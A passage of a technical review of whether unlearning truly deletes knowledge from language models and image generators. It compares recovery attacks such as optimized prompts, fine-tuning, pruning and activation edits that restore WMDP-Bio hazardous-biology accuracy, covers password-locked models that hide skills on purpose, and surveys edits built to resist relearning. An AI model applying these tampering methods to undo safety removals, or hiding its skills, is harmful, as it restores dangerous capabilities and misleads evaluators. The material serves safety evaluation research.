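Adding a large vector to a model's activations may weaken the original signal rather than overwrite it. Language models typically rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. If the added vector is 20 times as long as the original activations, rescaling shrinks the original signal to about a twentieth its usual size. Later layers still receive the signal, but it is too weak for them to use. Removing the added vector restores the original signal's strength and loses only the part of it that pointed in the same direction, one dimension out of thousands.

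A weight edit that removed RMU's vector raised an RMU model's WMDP-Bio accuracy to 61.2%. This is good evidence that the original signal was still in the activations, because removing the vector would not have recovered the capability if RMU had replaced them.

The source of the direction determines how much information about the answers the test could add. A tester can find the direction by comparing the edited model's activations on forbidden and ordinary text, which requires prompts about the subject but no answers. Another method compares the edited model with the base model, which can still give the answers. Even then, removing the same direction for every question can hardly supply hundreds of separate facts. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because an edit could add different vectors for different prompts or spread its changes over many directions.

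### Rebuilding the base model from its variants

In the limiting case, someone removes the entire edit and gets the base model back. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that this is possible when a developer publishes several LoRA versions of a model and keeps the original private. Each version $i$ has the weights

$$W_i'=W+M_i$$

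where $W$ is the original matrix, shared by all versions, and $M_i$ is the change made by fine-tuning. LoRA keeps the rank of $M_i$ low, which means that the change acts along only a few directions. One version alone does not determine $W$, since many different low-rank matrices could be subtracted from it. Several versions narrow the choice to a matrix from which all of them differ by a low-rank change.

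The method, called Spectral DeTuning, works as follows:

1. It averages the versions to get a first estimate of $W$.
2. It subtracts the estimate from each version and finds the closest low-rank matrix to what remains.
3. It subtracts those low-rank matrices from the versions and averages the results to get a better estimate.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, starting with a very low rank and gradually raising it.

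The calculation needs no data and never runs the model. It recovered the original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost exactly from five LoRA versions on a public website. LPIPS measures the visible difference between images, with 0 meaning no difference. Compared with the original model's images, the rebuilt model's images scored 0.009, while those from the fine-tuned versions averaged 0.514. For the language model Mistral-7B, the calculation needed 12 versions to reverse training on example conversations and 8 to reverse a later stage that used human preferences.

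Horwitz and colleagues did not test models that had unlearned something, and their method does not cover full fine-tuning. In principle, the method could apply to UCE, because setting the derivative of UCE's formula to zero shows that the rank of the change to each matrix is at most the number of text vectors in the erase list. Someone with enough UCE-edited versions of a private generator, each missing something different, might be able to rebuild the original.

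This would not show that any one edited model still contained its erased concept, because the other versions used in the attack contain the base model between them. A version that had unlearned cats could retain nothing about them and still help to rebuild a generator that draws them, with the other versions supplying the missing information. The attack is a reason for developers to be careful about which versions they publish, but it cannot test whether a concept has been deleted.

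### Adding noise during generation

Lu and colleagues intervened while edited image generators were drawing. Their lightest test gives the model the ordinary prompt and adds extra random noise after every denoising step:

$$\tilde x_{t-1}=(\tilde x_t-\alpha\,\epsilon_D)+\eta\,\epsilon$$

The part in parentheses is the normal step, $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the noise. An edit may steer the model away from a concept along its usual path, but the noise could put it on another path that still leads to the concept.

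For each prompt, they made 24 images with different amounts of noise and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept. This selection adds at most $\log_2 24\approx4.6$ bits of information about the concept per prompt, and the noise itself adds none, so a success is fairly good evidence that the model retained some of the concept.

It is less clear that the extra noise is responsible. A model that draws an object in 1% of attempts has a 21% chance of drawing it at least once in 24 independent attempts. The ESD-u model drew the erased concepts in 1.0% of images when prompted with their ordinary names and 27.7% in the noise test, so repeated attempts could explain much of the increase. With a standard sampler that adds a moderate amount of noise, the rate already reached 13.0% for ESD-u and 16.9% for UCE. Adding more noise than that raised UCE's rate only to 21.9%.

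Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that noise gives an edited model a nonzero probability of drawing the concept. The proof assumes that some of the concept remains, so it cannot show that any does. Its conclusion is also too weak to be useful, because normally distributed noise in principle gives even a model that never learned the concept a tiny probability of producing any image.

### Finishing a picture that the base model began

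In another test, the base model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. The table shows the share of images in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. It also includes the results for added noise and for inpainting, in which the edited model fills in a missing part of a picture.

| Method | Added noise | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Inpainting |
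|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | not tested | 78.0% | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| UCE | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 69.1% |
| ESD-x | 30.7% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 69.1% |
| RECE | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 68.2% |
| ESD-u | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 68.5% |
| STEREO | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 63.8% |
| Task vector | 11.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 66.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 61.7% |

After 5 steps, the unfinished image still looks like static. With Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, the picture accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in the latent at that point, and about 4% after 10 steps. But the latent is large. A signal of $n$ numbers with a signal-to-noise ratio $S$ can carry at most

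$$\frac{n}{2}\log_2(1+S)$$

bits. For the 16,384 numbers in the latent, that is roughly 200 bits after 5 steps and 500 after 10. The three tokens of a typical hard prompt hold at most 47. The unfinished image therefore has room for a good deal of help, such as the rough position and outline of a horn, although much of that room may go to the background.

Every edited model received the same kind of help, so the differences between their scores are more informative than the scores. The gradient ascent model drew the concept in only 1.1% of images, which is evidence against a 5-step start being enough to make almost any generator draw it. The UCE model drew it in 42.7%. Although gradient ascent also trains a model away from the concept, this gap suggests that much of what the UCE model drew came from its own weights.

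The results for RECE show why using more than one test can help. Optimized hard prompts recovered its erased concepts in only 7.2% of images, yet the model successfully finished 36.5% of the pictures after a 5-step start. The increase in STEREO's score between 5 and 10 steps is more ambiguous. The model may have retained enough of the concept to make use of the additional steps, or it may just have received more of the picture. Testing a generator never trained on the concept with the same pictures would show how much the start contributes.

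### Filling in a missing piece

For inpainting, Lu and colleagues covered a 225 by 225 pixel square in the middle of a 512 by 512 picture of the concept. About 81% of the picture stayed visible to the classifier, which is probably why all seven edited models scored within a narrow range, 61.7% to 69.1%, although the methods differ widely in the other tests. The surroundings must also account for part of the base model's 77.7%. The classifier's score on the same pictures with the square left blank would be a useful baseline.

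Lu and colleagues also used CLIP to compare the filled-in square alone with the concept's name. The base model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and ESD-u 23.9. ESD-u had ranked well above gradient ascent on the classifier scores, which are therefore a poor guide to what the models generated.

Lu and colleagues point out that the task vector model filled in recognizable pieces of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, although it had resisted learned words. But a model can fill a gap convincingly by copying the brushstrokes and colors around it, without knowing anything about Van Gogh. Restoring a detail that the rest of the picture gave no hint of would be stronger evidence that the model still knew the painting.

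The published version of the study adds a more direct kind of steering. Lu and colleagues train a small classifier to estimate whether an unfinished latent contains the concept. At each step, they shift the latent slightly in the direction that raises this estimate. They report that this revealed traces of the concept even in models that had resisted other tests. But each shift also adds information the classifier has learned about what the concept looks like, so strong enough steering might produce the concept in a generator that lacked it.

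### Adding a direction from the base model

Shi and colleagues' SAE-Audit copies part of the base model's response to a concept into the edited model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and some correspond to recognizable things such as fur or wheels.

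For a generator that has unlearned cats, the test has five stages:

1. It pairs prompts that differ only in the animal, such as a cat and a dog in the same street. It keeps the cases in which the base model draws the cat and the edited model does not.
2. It finds the three places in the U-Net where the base model's activations differ most between the two prompts.
3. It trains a sparse autoencoder at each place on the base model's activations, and uses it to describe both models.
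4. It picks ten features at each place that respond to cats in the base model and have lost that response in the edited one.
5. It adds those features, at the base model's values, to the edited model's activations at every denoising step and tests the result on new scenes.

The fourth stage ranks each feature by

$$V=A\,(1-R)$$

where $A$ measures how strongly and consistently the feature responds to cats in the base model, and $R$ is the share of that response that survives the edit, from 0 to 1. The last stage amounts to

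$$h'=h+\alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

at each of the three places. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ combines the ten chosen features and stays the same for every prompt and every part of the image. The tester sets its strength $\alpha$ on separate scenes.

Shi and colleagues applied the test to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six erasure methods (ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, SPEED and SDErasure) and 13 concepts: four objects, four artistic styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough suitable images. They counted a concept as recovered if the share of images showing it was at least 20 percentage points higher with the chosen features than with random features of matching strength, and a statistical test also favored the chosen features.

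By that standard, concepts came back in 40 of the 67 combinations. They came back in 26 of the 28 combinations with objects or nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 with styles or copyrighted content. All five successes with styles involved the painter Georges Seurat.

The total of 40 is somewhat generous because Shi and colleagues used two rules for choosing the three places in the U-Net, tested both on the same scenes, and counted a combination as recovered if either rule worked. One rule recovered 37 combinations and the other 22. They describe these results as exploratory, partly because they had already seen some test results when they made design decisions.

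The next table compares vectors under the more successful rule. It gives the average share of images in which a detector found the concept.

| Vector added to the edited model | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted content | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen features | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% |
| Whole average difference, without selecting features | 20% | 37% | 4% | 18% |
| Features chosen for another concept | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
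| Random features | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Base model, nothing added | 100% | 71% | 94% | 91% |

The tests with random features and features for other concepts rule out the explanation that any disturbance of the right size would bring the concept back, but they do not show whether the concept came from the edited model or from the added vector. Shi and colleagues caution that the dictionary and the vector both carry information about the target concept from the base model, and that the edited model may be building the concept from this information. They also found that the vector could make the concept appear even when the prompt did not mention it.

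The three vectors together can hold at least as much information as a learned word, so a success proves less than it would with a few real tokens or with rounding. The edited model must still turn the vectors into a picture of a cat, and nobody knows how well a generator trained without cats would do this.

The low scores for styles are not evidence that the styles were deleted either. The average difference without feature selection did better on styles than the chosen features, and brought back brushwork typical of Van Gogh, Monet and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner. A style may involve small changes to many features, most of which the test drops by keeping only ten features at each place.

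Detectors can also respond to parts of an object. Some images had cat fur but no cat, and in several bicycle tests, repeated bicycle frames filled the picture in place of the person the prompt asked for. In 31 of the 40 successful combinations, enough of the images also stayed close to the original scene, as measured with CLIP.

Shi and colleagues then ran new tests with the procedure fixed in advance, and recovery was weaker. In the main experiment, cats had returned in 76% of images from the UCE model. On fresh scenes, they returned in 7 of 48 images with the chosen features and none of 48 with random features, a gap of about 15 points that would have missed the 20-point threshold. Features chosen by a different method recovered cats in 21 of 48 images, so the original choice had missed much of what could be recovered. Three people also judged a sample of images from the UCE model and found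 a cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 with the chosen features and 1 of 20 with random ones. On FLUX.1-schnell, a newer generator that had unlearned the English springer spaniel, the dog returned in 11 of 48 images with the chosen features and 8 of 48 with random ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

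## Both routes compared on the same models

The recovery scores so far come from different models, edits and tests, so a difference in scores between a prompt and a fine-tune could have many causes. Che and colleagues ruled out most of these causes by running both kinds of attack on the same models. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same biology papers each time, and saved eight versions of the model during each training run. They also tested one model published by another group, for a total of 65 edited models.

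The comparison used eleven attacks, five of which changed only the prompt. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to choose tokens, BEAST chooses them by the probability the model assigns to the resulting text, a version of PAIR has another language model write and revise the added text, and the fifth was a prompt written by hand. The other six were tampering attacks, which disturbed the embeddings of the prompt's opening line (a kind of soft prompt), disturbed the activations in one layer, pruned the weights, or fine-tuned them in one of three ways. Each attack had to find one change that worked for every question, so it could not force the model toward a particular answer.

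The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best version from each method.

| Method | Before any attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
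| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

Representation rerouting trains the model so that its activations for forbidden text point at right angles to the original ones. RepNoise pushes them toward random noise, and PB&J removes directions that matter for the forget set but not for other text. The unlearning score is

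$$\frac{(\text{fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy})-(\text{fall in general ability})}{(\text{base model's WMDP-Bio accuracy})-25\%}$$

where general ability is an average of three tests, with half the weight on conversation. TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 42 points but general ability by 38, which leaves 4 points out of a possible 45, or 0.09. Its resistance to tampering is therefore weak evidence of a successful removal.

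For five of the eight methods, the best prompt raised accuracy by only one or two points. The best prompt for the base model raised its accuracy by five points, so the smaller gains may not reflect recovered knowledge. Tampering restored every model except TAR's to at least 57% accuracy. Prompt tests alone would have made representation rerouting (28%) look much more effective at removing knowledge than ELM (38%), but tampering brought both close to the base model.

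Prompts gave weak results even though searching for them took far more computation than fine-tuning. Che and colleagues count between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes through the model for GCG, and at most 16 for fine-tuning. The paper's appendix lists some longer fine-tuning runs, but these were still far shorter than the GCG searches.

### What the training text could have taught

Of the nine versions of the fine-tuning attack, four trained on papers from the forget set, four on general biology papers from the retain set, and one on Wikipedia articles. The forget set includes papers used to write the benchmark's questions, so training on it could re-teach some answers. The column for the best tampering attack shows the highest score regardless of the training text.

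The base model's results suggest that the attacks re-taught little. That model got 30% of the questions wrong, so it had room to improve, yet the best tampering attack raised its accuracy by only one point. The results with general biology papers are stronger evidence. A single training step on them raised accuracy by more than 25 points, or over 300 questions, for six of the eight methods. These papers came from the retain set, whose makers had excluded the forget-set papers and used keywords to filter out related topics.

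Two other studies give separate figures for training on text that does not contain the answers. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues made their models unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, so they could train on one subject and test on the other.

| Source | Edited model | Training text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Adversarial Perspective* | RMU | ten general biology examples | 29.9% | 61.6% |
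| *An Adversarial Perspective* | NPO | ten general biology examples | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Dang and colleagues | random vector | five cybersecurity examples | 26.8% | 58.1% |
| Dang and colleagues | truthfulness vector | five cybersecurity examples | 29.7% | 34.3% |
| Dang and colleagues | refusal vector | five cybersecurity examples | 26.2% | 28.1% |

The third row fits the idea of a shared block that training on either forgotten subject can weaken. It is hard to explain as re-teaching, because five documents about computer security cannot teach a model hundreds of facts about biology.

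Training on Wikipedia articles did much less. Dang and colleagues report that it failed to recover the forgotten knowledge. In Che and colleagues' tests, its pattern of results resembled those from pruning and from prompts found without gradients, rather than the pattern from training on biology. The training text apparently doesn't need to contain the answers, but it may need to be close enough to a forgotten subject to trigger the block. *An Adversarial Perspective* calls its ten biology examples "unrelated" to the tested knowledge, which is true of the facts in them but not of their subject.

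### Three components and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues also asked whether the attacks exploit the same weaknesses. They made a table of how much each of the 11 attacks raised the accuracy of each of the 65 models, with a row for each model and a column for each attack. They gave less weight to models with low unlearning scores, then applied principal component analysis, a method for finding a few patterns that account for most of the differences between models.

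Three numbers per model were enough to capture 89% of the variation in attack results. If every attack exploited an unrelated weakness to a similar extent, describing a model would take about eleven. Che and colleagues conclude that different attacks work through related mechanisms.

Part of this result comes from how similar some of the attacks are. The success rates of the input attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another. If five attacks all correlated at 0.88, a single component would capture

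$$\frac{1+4\times0.88}{5}\approx 90\%$$

of their variation, once each was put on the same scale. The five input attacks were therefore close to one measurement repeated five times. The analysis as described also does not put the attacks on a common scale. Fine-tuning gains were often several times larger than gains from prompts, so differences in fine-tuning probably dominate the total. And the 65 models come from only eight methods, with versions from the same training run likely to resemble one another.

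The first component mainly separated full and LoRA fine-tuning on biology from all the other attacks. This supports treating prompts and fine-tuning as different tests, even if they partly exploit the same weaknesses.

### Fine-tuning against the best prompt

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five input attacks. This result is more convincing because the comparison included more input attacks than fine-tuning attacks. Che and colleagues then tried an attack developed by the UK AI Security Institute and known only to the team members who worked there. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

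Fine-tuning on biology gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could do, but the embedding attack, the activation attack, pruning and training on Wikipedia tracked the success of prompts more closely. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst result from any prompt, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. Allowing them did not consistently improve predictions of the average result. Success on WMDP-Bio also did not carry over well to a separate biology test from the Institute.

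In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the study, Casper (2025) concludes that if fine-tuning finds a hidden capability at least as well as any other method, a model that resists brief fine-tuning should also resist prompts. Developers could then use fine-tuning tests to argue that even a model with private weights is safe.

### A prompt search fitted to the edit

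The gap between the routes is smaller when researchers tailor the prompt search to the edit they are testing. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* compared the routes in 2024 on Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. The comparison included a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) to refuse questions about the subject. Refusal training isn't meant to delete anything, so this model helps check whether a test can find knowledge that is probably still there.

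| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimized prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Pruning | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

For RMU, the 2024 study's prompt recovered 24 of the 34.5 points that unlearning had removed, or 70%. The best prompt in Che and colleagues' study recovered 8 of 44 points, or 18%. Che and colleagues used a different base model and standard attacks, whereas the 2024 study used Enhanced GCG, a version of GCG adapted to the way RMU works. Some of the answers could also have leaked from the base model into the 2024 study's prompt.

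The refusal-trained model reached only 49.0% with an optimized prompt, though it had probably kept most of the knowledge. A model could therefore score around 50% after a prompt search even if little or none of its knowledge had been deleted. Fine-tuning recovered more, reaching 57.3%, but it also missed some of the knowledge.

Training on 1,000 general biology examples fully restored all three models. NPO looks the most thorough in the table, and the paper suggests that it may remove knowledge more deeply than RMU, but the NPO model's score after five examples mostly reflects how little training it received.

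Prompts are also sensitive to formatting. Chat programs wrap each message in a fixed template, and a prompt optimized with the template may not work without it. One such prompt raised accuracy to 51.4% with the template but only to 31.2% without it. When the researchers used the template throughout, the optimized prompt slightly outperformed five-example fine-tuning on the NPO model (49.4% vs. 47.6%).

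### Variants of RMU

Dang and colleagues repeated this set of tests in 2026 on models that unlearned by adding a fixed vector to the activations for forbidden text. The vector was either random or associated with a trait such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. The base model, again Zephyr-7B, scored 63.9%.

| Vector | Plain questions | Optimized prompt | Five forget-set examples | Pruning | Removing a direction |
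|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 30.1% | 59.0% | 57.2% | 62.8% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 33.1% | 25.3% | 56.1% | 62.8% |
| Sentiment | 26.5% | 26.3% | 29.1% | 49.9% | 63.8% |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 41.4% | 44.8% | 47.6% | 62.5% |

Fine-tuning beat the prompt in three of the four models, but by very different amounts. In the model with the truthfulness vector, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 29.7% to 25.3% and the MMLU score from 54.9% to 47.4%. Training on five examples seems to have damaged that model without restoring the knowledge, but a somewhat larger set of examples did restore it.

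Removing a direction gave the most consistent results, restoring every model to within two points of the base model. So fine-tuning is not always the best way to recover a capability through weights. A tester who had tried only five examples would have missed nearly all of the recoverable capability in two of these four models.

### Why fine-tuning is not a guaranteed upper bound

Nothing in mathematics requires fine-tuning to do better than prompts. Let $A(\theta,p)$ be the accuracy of a model with weights $\theta$ and added prompt $p$. Let $p_0$ be the ordinary prompt, and $D$ the set of weight changes that a brief fine-tune can reach. The best possible results for the two routes are

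$$\max_p A(\theta,p)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\delta\in D}A(\theta+\delta,p_0)$$

Either can be larger. A prompt can have an effect that no small change to the weights reproduces, and the reverse is also true.

An inequality does hold if the tester may change both at once:

$$\max_{\delta\in D,\;p}A(\theta+\delta,p)\ \ge\ \max_pA(\theta,p)$$

The best result from changing both weights and prompts is at least as good as the best from prompts alone, because the tester can always leave the weights alone and use the best prompt. But an actual fine-tune finds only one result, which may be far from the best. Allowing larger weight changes doesn't help, because with enough training on the answers, any capable model would score 100%. The bound would then hold, but the score wouldn't show what the edited model had kept.

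The best prompt beat fine-tuning on one of the 65 models, and a single new attack beat it on five. In a parallel experiment with models trained to refuse harmful requests, Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning generally did not outperform Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. Fine-tuning is a good way to look for hidden knowledge, but a prompt may still recover knowledge that fine-tuning does not.

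### The same ten objects in image generators

No study of image generators is as large as Che and colleagues' comparison, but the results of two smaller studies can be compared. Pham and colleagues searched for learned words, while Liu and Zhang fine-tuned the weights. Both studies tested ESD and UCE on the same ten objects and used the same type of image classifier. The base model averaged 77.9% in Pham and colleagues' study and 74.9% in Liu and Zhang's.

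| Edit | Object | Learned word | DreamBooth | Reversed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | average of ten | 60.1% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| ESD | French horn | 81.6% | 76.5% | 100% |
| ESD | golf ball | 28.6% | 33.8% | 95.3% |
| ESD | tench | 59.7% | 19.8% | 72.0% |
| UCE | average of ten | 59.4% | 58.3% | 48.8% |
| UCE | French horn | 99.4% | 81.0% | 99.3% |
| UCE | golf ball | 18.6% | 15.0% | 90.5% |
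| UCE | tench | 20.6% | 29.5% | 4.5% |

On average, the two routes recovered similar amounts. For ESD, the learned word recovered more than one kind of fine-tuning but less than the other, and for UCE it recovered slightly more than both. Neither route was consistently better across individual objects.

The golf ball scores suggest that where a method gets its information can matter more than whether it changes the weights. Learned words and DreamBooth both relied on example pictures, and both did badly on golf balls after either edit. Like DreamBooth, the reversed objective changed the weights, but it used no example pictures and recovered more than 90%. If its target came from the base model, as the results suggest, then its information about golf balls came directly from that model.

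The similar averages are only rough evidence, because the experiments differed. Each group used its own edited models, and Liu and Zhang's UCE models, which were less thoroughly edited, still drew the objects 11.2% of the time, compared with 2.9% in the other study. The word searches ran for at least twice as many steps as the fine-tunes. All three methods may also have supplied part of the concept. The results show that both routes can make these generators draw erased objects again, but they don't show that both recover the same amount of surviving knowledge.

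### Why the gap is wider in text

In Che and colleagues' study, fine-tuning beat prompts by at least 23 points for every method except TAR. This differs from the results for images partly because the input attacks had to use real tokens, while a learned word can take any value. Hard prompts for image models have the same restriction, and Lu and colleagues usually recovered far less with them than with learned words.

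The tasks also differ in size. A learned word has to bring back one object, and the search can fit it to pictures of that object. In the text tests, one prompt had to work for more than a thousand questions, but the search used only 64, which contain little information about most of the others. Some of the apparent advantage in the image tests may therefore come from the extra information given to the search.

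The edits also act in different places. UCE changes what the model generates from particular names, so a search can look for an input that avoids those names. RMU disturbs the activations whenever the model detects the forbidden subject. A question about biology can hardly avoid that subject, but fine-tuning can weaken the disturbance.

Soft prompts offer a partial test of these explanations. If the restriction to real tokens were the whole problem, a soft prompt should do about as well as fine-tuning in a language model. Schwinn and colleagues' best shared soft prompt brought their edited model most of the way back to the base model's score on Harry Potter. But in Che and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning was especially effective even compared with the embedding attack. That attack could change only the embeddings in the opening line, and only by a limited distance, so it had less freedom than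 the learned words used for images. Separating the explanations would require testing hard prompts, soft prompts and fine-tuning with the same examples on the same edited models, in both text and images.

### Skills hidden on purpose

Nobody knows how much knowledge is left to find in an ordinary edited model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding skills behind a password. They trained language models to answer well if the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and a recovery test succeeds if the model reaches that score without it.

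The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and critiques of code. Most of the locked models had about seven billion weights, and the weak model they imitated on three of the tasks had one billion.

Fine-tuning on good example answers restored three of the four skills to nearly their scores with the password. For tasks that require long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred. A model can't learn to program from one solved problem, so it must already have had the skill. The weak model is a rough control because it had trained on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems and was still weak, although it was also smaller.

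Code critiques were the exception, because training on the reference critiques left the model well below its score with the password, however many examples the researchers used. The model's hidden critiques were better than the reference ones because the researchers had trained it further on preferences between answers. When they used the strong model's own critiques as examples, the score came very close to the one with the password. Examples from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, brought back only part of the hidden performance.

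Recovery also spread between subjects. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on either programming or mathematics helped unlock the other, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked was not very effective. Similarly, in the biology results, text from a forgotten subject restored much more than Wikipedia articles did.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training favors the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and critiques, provided the locked model already gave good answers sometimes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated answers so poor that it rarely produced a correct one to learn from. A model locked to produce random tokens never improved.

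Skills may be harder to recover if a model was trained to hide them from the start. In a small artificial task, models locked during initial training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning, though all were eventually unlocked.

Greenblatt and colleagues did not measure how often a prompt search succeeds. They consider their models poorly suited to such a test because they made no special effort to protect the lock against prompts that try to get around it. A weakly protected lock would make prompt search look more effective than it is.

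The password is a working prompt for each of these models, but finding it by trial and error could be hopeless. A password of eight random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{36}$ possible forms, and if a model responds only to the complete password, partly correct guesses provide little information to guide the search. In the critique task, the password also outperformed fine-tuning on the reference critiques, so a model's score after fine-tuning can be well below its score with the right prompt.

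## Removal methods that resist recovery

After fine-tuning, some edited classifiers could again recognize nearly all the forgotten airplanes, while others recognized fewer. To find out why, Siddiqui and colleagues compared each edited model's weights with the base model's in two ways.

### Distance from the base model

Their first measure was the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of weights,

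$$\|\theta_{\text{edited}}-\theta_{\text{base}}\|_2$$

SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabeling (training the classifier on random labels for the forgotten images) moved the weights only a short distance, and what they removed was easy to recover. Methods that shrink the weights while training on the retain set moved them further and resisted recovery better.

The second measure, linear mode connectivity, concerns the models that lie on the straight line between the two:

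$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{edited}}$$

Siddiqui and colleagues measured the accuracy of these mixtures as $\lambda$ went from 0 to 1. Accuracy never collapsed between the base model and the SCRUB model, but it did between the base model and the retrained model, even though those two had started from the same random weights. Fine-tuning lowers the loss in small steps, so it might return an edited model to the base model if a low-loss path connects them, whereas a barrier of high loss would obstruct that return.

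Three methods build on these observations. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then trains the model on the retain set to repair it. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the base model. Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) tries to build a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint between the two models.

The first two methods resisted fine-tuning much better than the older ones. CBFT did less well because it moved the weights only a little, even though it produced a higher barrier than the other edits. The distance the weights moved was therefore a better predictor of resistance than the height of the barrier. However, the most resistant classifiers were also the least accurate on new images.

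Rounding the weights did not distinguish the methods, because it brought back no forgotten photographs even in the SCRUB model, where fine-tuning reverses the unlearning almost completely. Accuracy stayed the same until the precision fell to about 8 bits, when the classifiers collapsed. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that language models are more vulnerable to rounding because they have so many weights that unlearning changes each one very little.

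### Whether distance causes the resistance

Weight Dist Reg provides some evidence that moving a model's weights farther from their original values makes removed capabilities harder to recover. Rewarding this distance increased resistance, even as a second step after SCRUB or Circuit Breakers. But the extra training changed more than the distance, and it may also have overwritten the weights that held the forgotten images.

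Distance alone cannot make a removal resist recovery. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Shuffling the neurons in every layer moves the weights a long way and would usually put a barrier on the straight line too. Yet fine-tuning works the same way on the shuffled network, so the forgotten images would return just as fast. Distance is more plausibly a sign that an edit has disturbed a lot of what the weights contained.

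### Noise and relearning time

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, also add noise, but they do it throughout unlearning. Each step of their method, Influence Eliminating Unlearning, is

$$\theta_t=\alpha\,\theta_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{random}}-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}+c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$$

The first two terms mix the current weights with fresh random ones. The third improves performance on the retain set, and the last raises the loss on the forget set.

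To measure resistance, they fine-tune the edited model on the forget set for $K$ steps and add up how far its loss $L_t$ still is from the lowest possible value $L^*$:

$$\text{delay}=\sum_{t=0}^{K}(L_t-L^*)$$

In one test, a classifier unlearned 30% of the training images in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The version with noise differed from the retrained model by an average of 2.4 percentage points across three accuracy scores and a membership inference test, compared with 5.0 for simply training on the retain set. The version with noise also had a long relearning delay.

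In Stable Diffusion, the noise made relearning slightly faster instead of slower. When Tran and Woo added it to an ESD edit meant to remove nudity, the share of images with nudity fell from 41.3% to 22.4%, but the relearning delay also fell, from 538 to 524. Adding both noise and gradient ascent shortened the delay further, to 517. Tran and Woo suspect the optimizer is the cause, because their theory assumes plain gradient descent and they trained the generator with Adam.

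The delay is also an imperfect measure of relearning speed. Suppose two models halve their remaining loss at every step, one starting 8 above the minimum and the other 4 above it. Their delays approach 16 and 8, although both learn at the same rate. A badly damaged model can therefore score well. The delay means little unless it is compared with the retrained model's delay, because the test trains on the forgotten material itself.

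### Moving the edit to weaker directions

Xiao and colleagues had found that relearning mostly reverses changes along the strongest directions in a language model's activations. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes those directions before it computes the unlearning loss:

$$P_\perp(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(h\cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation, and the other $v_k$ are the strongest directions of variation around that average. The loss then acts only along the weaker directions that remain.

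MCU alone usually helped only a little. The best results came from combining it with two earlier methods. MLP Breaking trains the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers to point at right angles to the original ones, and Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes strong shared directions from the training gradients. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts after fine-tuning on the others, and the lowest MMLU score among the three edited models, compared with 65.1% for the base model.

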